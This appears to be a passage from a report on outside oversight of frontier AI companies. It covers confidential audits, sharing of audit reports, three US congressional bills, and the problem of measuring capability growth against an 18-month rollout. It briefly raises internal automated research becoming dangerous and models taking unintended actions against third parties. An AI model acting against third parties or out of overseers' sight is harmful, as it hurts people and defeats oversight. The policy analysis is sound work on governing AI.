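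Companies also have reason to worry that an auditor who sees how they train their models could later join a competitor or become a target for spies. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. AI could also summarise documents that the company can't share directly, though someone would then have to check the summaries. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers, and let security testers probe their systems. An AI company's training methods may be more valuable to a rival than most of what those outsiders see, but these arrangements show that a company can allow outside checks and still protect confidential information.

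Under the proposal, a company's board and executives would receive the full audit report, as would regulators in some cases, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. This would help with the Anthropic assessment, where the main difficulty is that no public authority has evaluated the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz endorses the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would be quicker and need no new law. But members of Congress would need technical help to interpret evidence that METR's and Anthropic's own researchers are still uncertain about.

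### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would give the federal government a permanent role. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would not override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement addresses the risk that members of the public will misuse a model, but automated research can become dangerous inside a company that never applies to release anything.

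The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closer to addressing that problem. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a new internal model when researchers first use it, without waiting for a risk report. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

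A limit on growth would require the regulator to measure the pace of progress, and the estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on the method. The regulator would have to fix the method in advance, or every company could defend itself with whichever method gave the lowest figure. Government evaluators would also have to come from the same small pool as private auditors.

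Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, so the first government evaluators would examine models with horizons 32 times as long as today's.
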